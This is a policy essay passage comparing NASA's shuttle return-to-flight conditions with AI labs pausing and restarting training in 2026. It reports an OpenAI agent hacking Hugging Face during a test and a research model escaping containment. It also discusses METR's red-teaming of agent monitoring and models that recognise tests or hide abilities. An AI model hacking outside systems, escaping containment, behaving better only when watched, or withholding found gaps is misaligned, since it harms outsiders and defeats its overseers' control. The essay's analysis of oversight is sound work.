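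They had similar complaints about the closure packages, which they said relied on "mass, rather than accuracy". Many contained presentation slides where the group expected engineering reports. When members asked for more detail, NASA replied that the engineers who could provide it were busy preparing for launch and "doing real work". NASA submitted some packages early, apparently to find out what it would take for the group to pass them. Other members were more positive: Anders called NASA's support for the group commendable, and Covey told Kestenbaum (2005) that the agency was doing a reasonable job of correcting the shuttle's problems.

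### Outside reviewers at AI companies

The closest AI equivalent of a closure package is a safety case of the kind OpenAI proposed, and it could go wrong in the same ways. A company could submit hundreds of pages that never address the main risk, ask the reviewers what would satisfy them and write that, or soften its assumptions after a bad result. Reviewers could prevent some of this by publishing how they interpret each restart condition, including the inputs and the pass mark, before the company runs its tests.

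The outside reviewers in 2026 had a much smaller job than the Task Group. Two researchers, from METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, spent three weeks with deep access to the system OpenAI used to watch its internal AI agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, published on 22 October 2026, reported gaps in the system as it stood in July. The findings became public three weeks after OpenAI's second pause ended, whereas the Task Group released its verdicts four weeks before Discovery flew. OpenAI may have learned of the problems much earlier, but nobody outside the company could use the report to judge whether it was ready to resume.

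METR did publish under its own name, which matters because a company has an interest in what a reviewer says about it. The Task Group also had strong arrangements for reporting independently. It debated its verdicts in public and posted recordings of the meetings on its website. NASA saw drafts of the interim reports, but only to review technical points. Some of the evidence stayed secret because of export controls and contractors' commercial rights, but the group still announced its conclusions. AI companies would have similar reasons to withhold details of their security. Even the harshest criticism was published, though only after the flight. *Independent Task Group Stands Down, Members Criticize NASA's Return to Flight Work* reports Covey's explanation that the Administrator had asked for the members' personal observations to go in an annex.

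The larger difference is that METR's researchers had no list of restart conditions to check. They could report problems with the monitoring, but OpenAI had not committed to any standard the monitoring had to meet before training resumed.

### Tests that a model can recognise

Unlike the foam on a shuttle's tank, an AI model may recognise that it is being tested. It may then behave better than it otherwise would, or hide an ability that would worry the testers. A safety case that relied on the model's good behaviour in tests would then provide little evidence that the model was safe.

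NASA's tests were also imperfect, because engineers on the ground could not be sure how the repair materials would behave in weightlessness. But NASA could expect more realistic tests to give more reliable results. Realism also helps when testing an AI model, but a more capable model may be better at detecting whatever is still artificial about the test. Testers who see good behaviour therefore cannot easily tell whether the model would behave that way unobserved.

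Bad results are still informative. An OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face during a test, and the company slowed its training anyway. Reviewers should therefore give a failure more weight than a pass.

Tests of containment and shutdown do not need the model's cooperation. Their results depend on the equipment and the staff, so they are much closer to firing foam at a wing panel. Records of a model's everyday work are also useful, because routine tasks give it less reason to suspect a test. But these records are only as reliable as the monitoring that produced them, so gaps like those METR found are very serious. Reviewers could also give a model the same task in settings that look more and less like a test. If its behaviour changed a lot, they would have good reason to distrust its other test results.

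Sometimes the reviewers will have to say that they cannot tell whether a condition has been met. Three days before the Task Group's final vote, for example, NASA's own engineering safety centre said it did not understand the ice on parts of the tank well enough to assign a level of risk. The Task Group counted the unfinished work on ice as a reason to find R3.3-2 unmet. An agreement to pause AI development could adopt the same rule and treat a condition as unmet until there is good evidence that the developer has satisfied it.

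## Deciding to restart with conditions unmet

The Task Group announced its three "not met" verdicts on 27 June 2005, two days before NASA's flight readiness review, where managers recommend for or against a launch. The group had refused to judge whether the shuttle was safe to fly, so its verdicts did not ground the shuttle. *NASA Fails to Fully Meet Final Return to Flight Recommendations* (Malik, 2005) reported that the decision lay with the Administrator, Michael Griffin. Griffin said the group had performed a "valuable public service" and that he expected a healthy debate at the review.

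Some of the people who had criticised NASA were content for it to fly. Covey said he would have no concern about flying on Discovery himself. *Board: Shuttle safe despite missing 3 recommendations* (Harwood, 2005) reports that Harold Gehman, the retired admiral who had led the accident board, thought NASA had done enough on repair even without a certified method. Gehman wanted NASA to work on preventing debris, photographing the launch, inspecting the orbiter and repairing it. NASA had to attempt all four, but it could do less on some if it did very well at others. That is a reasonable way to think about layers of protection, but it meant that the weak repair methods were tolerable only if NASA was right about the debris.

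### The case for accepting the risk

An accepted risk is a known hazard that managers formally decide to live with instead of removing. NASA conceded that it could not stop the tank from shedding critical debris, so it had to argue that the remaining danger was small enough to accept.

The Return to Flight Task Group described how NASA built this argument. Analysts first ruled out debris that was too small or slow to matter, or had no path to the orbiter. They then simulated strikes from five areas of foam and four places where ice formed. For each source, the estimated chance of critical damage to the carbon panels was below 1 in 10,000. For the tiles, the estimates ranged from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. NASA believed these figures were pessimistic but lacked the time and data to refine them.

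Two of the four highest estimates for the tiles were for ice on the pipe that carried liquid oxygen down the side of the tank. The foam simulations used physical models of how foam breaks away, but for ice the engineers had to make up plausible distributions from a handful of tests. NASA therefore had estimates for a hazard that its own Engineering and Safety Center had said on 24 June it could not yet rate. The centre also wanted better controls on the ice before the flight, but senior managers accepted the ice risk the same day.

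NASA had no calculation for ice around the doors on the orbiter's underside. It relied on the fact that earlier flights had returned without severe damage in that area. Crippen and colleagues pointed out that NASA had reasoned the same way about foam before Columbia. They also criticised the document in which NASA recorded its accepted risks, which had no named authors or approval signatures. One entry gave only the phrase "Acceptable Risk" as its rationale for accepting a risk. They had expected the document to give a reason for tolerating each hazard for a limited time and a plan for eventually removing it.

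Griffin had already shown he was willing to delay a launch. Soon after his appointment, he intervened at a technical review and made the programme's managers treat ice from the tank as critical debris. He then moved the launch from May to July so workers could fit a heater. Crippen and colleagues thought NASA might otherwise have launched with the foam ramp gone but a known ice hazard still in place. In a message that SpaceRef published, the shuttle manager Wayne Hale recalled colleagues' fears that nobody would be able to make a hard decision once the tank had reached the launch site. He agreed that it gets harder to pull back as a launch approaches, but said the ice tests had left no doubt this time.

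### A restart in stages

NASA called the next two missions test flights, although the Task Group noted in its executive summary that NASA had planned them as much to service the space station as to run tests. Both had to launch in daylight so that cameras on the ground, in aircraft and on the shuttle could record any debris. On the second day of each flight, the crew would scan the wing edges and nose with sensors on a 50-foot (15-metre) boom. As the shuttle approached the station, the station's crew would photograph its underside.

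If the astronauts found damage they could not repair, they would shelter on the station until the shuttle Atlantis came for them. NASA planned this refuge only for the two test flights. The Task Group expected that using it would end the shuttle programme and quite possibly the station programme too.

These precautions were the best part of the restart, because they helped NASA find out whether it was wrong and gave the crew somewhere to go if it was. But the accident board had wanted the ground cameras in the formal launch criteria, and NASA put them in a different document. Managers could therefore launch with fewer than three useful views without a waiver. The Task Group had some concerns about this but still found the condition met.

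### What the flight of July 2005 showed

Discovery launched on 26 July 2005. About two minutes later, a piece of foam about 36 inches (91 centimetres) long and 11 inches (28 centimetres) wide came off the tank, according to NASA's *Return to Flight External Tank, ET-119*. Harwood had reported a month earlier that engineers expected nothing heavier than about half an ounce (14 grams), and this piece weighed about 30 times as much.

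| | Columbia, 2003 | Discovery, 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the foam | Ramp over a fitting that joined the orbiter to the tank | Ramp that shielded pipes and cables from the airflow |
| Weight | 1.67 pounds (0.76 kg) | About 1 pound (0.45 kg) |
| Time after launch | 81.7 seconds | 127 seconds |
| Result | Broke a hole in the left wing | Missed the orbiter |

The foam came from a protuberance air load ramp. In its final return-to-flight plan, NASA (2007) explained why it had left this ramp on the tank. It knew the ramp was large enough to be dangerous and had made it the top priority for checking. But the ramps had lost foam on only two flights, both in the early 1980s, and NASA thought their record since then was excellent. Engineers cut open similar ramps, scanned those due to fly, and found no unacceptable defects. They replaced the first 10 feet (3 metres) of this ramp, mainly to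 reach a joint underneath. The NASA *External Tank Tiger Team Interim Report* (2005) found that the foam had come off the older section, which engineers had not replaced.

The simulations had not covered this ramp separately because NASA assumed its estimate for a similar ramp higher up the tank would apply. The predictions also covered only one kind of foam failure, in which pressure inside a hidden void blows out a chunk.

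The most likely cause turned out to be cracks that formed when workers filled the tank with very cold propellant. Another tank that had been filled twice but never launched had deep cracks in the same ramp, while a third that had never been filled had none. Inspecting a ramp before the tank was filled could not have revealed the cracks, and NASA had never cut open the foam on a tank after filling it. NASA could have found the cracks without a flight, although managers often defended flying as the only way to learn more.

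NASA later wrote that the large pieces of foam had come off when they posed little risk to the orbiter. But NASA's own rule treated foam as a critical threat until 135 seconds after launch, when the air became too thin to drive it into the orbiter hard enough to cause critical damage. The piece from the PAL ramp came off eight seconds before that. Hale was more candid at a conference on risk, where he said "We were lucky," according to Space.com's *NASA's PAL Ramp Foam Problem a Lesson in Failure, Shuttle Chief Says*. Crippen and colleagues had written before the launch that nobody should ever have to say such a thing about human spaceflight.

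NASA announced that high-resolution cameras added after Columbia had recorded the loose foam, but it did not specify which ones. "The cameras worked well. The foam did not," Griffin said. Astronomy's *NASA grounds shuttle fleet again* described pictures taken from the orbiter after the tank separated, which showed a matching gouge in the ramp. Condition R3.4-2 required such pictures. The condition on ground cameras may have mattered less, since it required views only until the boosters separated, a few seconds before the foam came off. NASA might have noticed the loss anyway, but the conditions it had met made that much more likely.

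NASA grounded the fleet again, and no shuttle flew for almost a year.

The Task Group's verdict on the tank was therefore right on the main point. The group had warned that engineers had concentrated on one way of losing foam and left others unaddressed, though it had not predicted that this ramp would fail. If its Technical Panel had won the vote, the public record would have listed the debris condition as met a month before the foam fell. The verdict had little effect on the launch, however. Griffin knew about the hazard and accepted it, and the shuttle got through the flight partly by luck.

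### Flying again over objections

NASA removed both of these ramps, about 37 pounds (17 kilograms) of foam, before the second test flight. That left more than 30 smaller blocks of foam, called ice/frost ramps, over the brackets that held the pipes and cables. Three of these had also lost foam in 2005. NASA tried a new design, but it failed in a wind tunnel, and in April 2006 managers decided to fly the old one. They again relied partly on its performance on earlier flights, and they worried that an untested change could make matters worse.

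NASA's engineers rated the hazard "probable/catastrophic", meaning they would expect foam from these ramps to cause catastrophic damage over about 100 flights. Harwood (2006) reported in *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes* that no shuttle had ever flown with a system in this category, which NASA formally classed as an unacceptable risk. Bryan O'Connor, the agency's safety chief, and Chris Scolese, its chief engineer, both voted against the launch. They wrote on the flight certificate that they were "no-go" but did not object to NASA going ahead, because the crew could take refuge on the station.

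Others besides these two opposed the launch. NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006) quoted a group of propulsion engineers from three NASA centres, who wrote that a "catastrophic outcome could easily happen in the life of the program".

Griffin explained his decision at a briefing that NASA (2006) broadcast. "Advisors advise," he said, and the Administrator has to decide. He doubted that the hazard was probable, since the shuttle had flown 114 times without losing a vehicle to these ramps and had only about 16 flights left. He also noted that the models predicted more trouble than the flights had shown. Both points are fair, but the flight record was weaker evidence than it sounds. At the 95 per cent confidence level, 114 flights without such a loss are compatible with a risk of up to about 2.6 per cent per flight. At that upper limit, the chance of losing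 an orbiter over 16 flights would be roughly one in three.

Griffin's stronger argument was that he was risking the programme, not the crew. Foam damage would not stop the orbiter from reaching space, and the astronauts could then wait on the station for rescue. He admitted that he would have had to think harder about launching if they had not had that option. O'Connor agreed, but said that sending a rescue shuttle with the same ramps would be a difficult decision.

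Discovery launched on 4 July 2006 and landed safely on 17 July, though one safe flight does not show that O'Connor and Scolese were wrong. The decision to launch was better than the one in 2005, even though the rating was worse, because NASA had named the hazard, recorded the objections, and accepted the risk for a few flights while a team worked on a new design.

### OpenAI's restarts

OpenAI approved its own restarts in 2026, with its own confidence in the safeguards as the test.

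OpenAI set out its new rules in November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Its most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the containment. The company has introduced safety cases, and it requires a review before its own staff can use a research model and another before the model is released to the public. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

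Thirty-five seconds is a real improvement on September, when a run continued for about two and a half hours after the alert. But that time is measured from the order, so it excludes the time someone takes to notice a problem and decide to act. Also, a model used to test the containment could find a gap and not report it.

The staged reviews resemble NASA's test flights because each step exposes more people only after someone has looked at the evidence. However, the incidents behind both of OpenAI's pauses happened during testing or research, before a model would have reached the later reviews. OpenAI's September guidelines proposed requiring a safety case before a training run could continue, and that would be early enough to help. AI developers also have no fallback like the space station, since stopping a job does not undo a hack on another company.

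OpenAI's second pause began less than five weeks after it announced the first. Like NASA before its second grounding, OpenAI had fixed the failure it knew about and then had a related one. NASA removed one foam ramp and then lost foam from another. OpenAI restricted its models' internet access after the Hugging Face hack, and a research model then found another way out.

The comparison is loose. OpenAI resumed work in stages after its first pause, so there was no single restart comparable to a launch. The two-week halt applied to models that OpenAI meant to release, while the September incident involved a research model, so the second pause does not prove that the first ended too early. The second pause also lasted 11 days, whereas NASA spent almost a year finding out why the foam had cracked and redesigning the tank.

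### The pressure from rivals

While NASA waited, nobody else could fly the shuttle. A paused AI developer has many competitors, and some may be less careful. If a cautious company stays paused because one condition is unmet, companies that set no conditions could end up with the most advanced models.

Dario Amodei opposes a general pause partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. He prefers limited delays, such as the one to Anthropic's next model.

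Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project replies that limited delays will not be enough, because the safety work would take longer than the American lead over China allows. He therefore wants a halt followed by negotiations. Whether this would work depends on how China would respond, which neither man can know in advance.

Lifland's fallback is to restart without a deal if the talks fail and China seems determined to race. That would mean resuming with the safety conditions unmet, much as Griffin did, because waiting had become more dangerous than going ahead. It could be the right decision. But a rival's progress only makes waiting more dangerous. It is not evidence that a model is safe, and anyone who restarts for this reason should say so instead of declaring the conditions met.

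NASA's experience also suggests that AI developers would be under pressure to restart even without competition. NASA needed the shuttle to finish building the station before the fleet retired in 2010, and Griffin cited that deadline in 2006 when he said NASA would have to accept some risk to the programme. A developer with no rivals would still have investors, customers and a release schedule.

### When outsiders bear the risk

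O'Connor and Scolese accepted being overruled because they thought the danger was to the orbiter rather than the crew. The astronauts on board also knew about the foam and had chosen to fly. The shuttle still posed some risk to the public, as Columbia's breakup over Texas had shown. Unlike the astronauts, Hugging Face had no say in whether OpenAI ran the test in which an agent hacked it. If the fears about superintelligence are justified, almost everyone at risk from a bad restart would be an outsider.

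Griffin and the managers of an AI company also answer to different people. Griffin was a public official, appointed by the President and accountable to Congress, and he took a risk with a publicly owned vehicle. When a company's managers overrule their advisers, they may be protecting the firm's revenue while putting other people at risk. NASA's advisory system would therefore be weaker inside a company, even if the company copied it exactly.

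Giving the outside checkers a veto over restarting could backfire, as the shuttle case shows. The Task Group concluded that the tank would always shed some debris, so a veto tied to its reading of R3.2-1 might have grounded the fleet permanently. Members who knew that a "not met" verdict would end the programme might also have felt more pressure to vote the other way. The group could be so frank partly because it did not have to decide whether the shuttle would fly again.

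Advice that managers can overrule is probably enough when a failure would waste only the company's own time and money. But if a condition protects other people, such as by keeping a model from attacking outside computers, a public authority should decide whether to allow a restart, using the checkers' published findings. The authority could still waive a condition that proved impossible to meet, as Griffin in effect did, but it would have to give its reasons and set a date for reviewing the risk.
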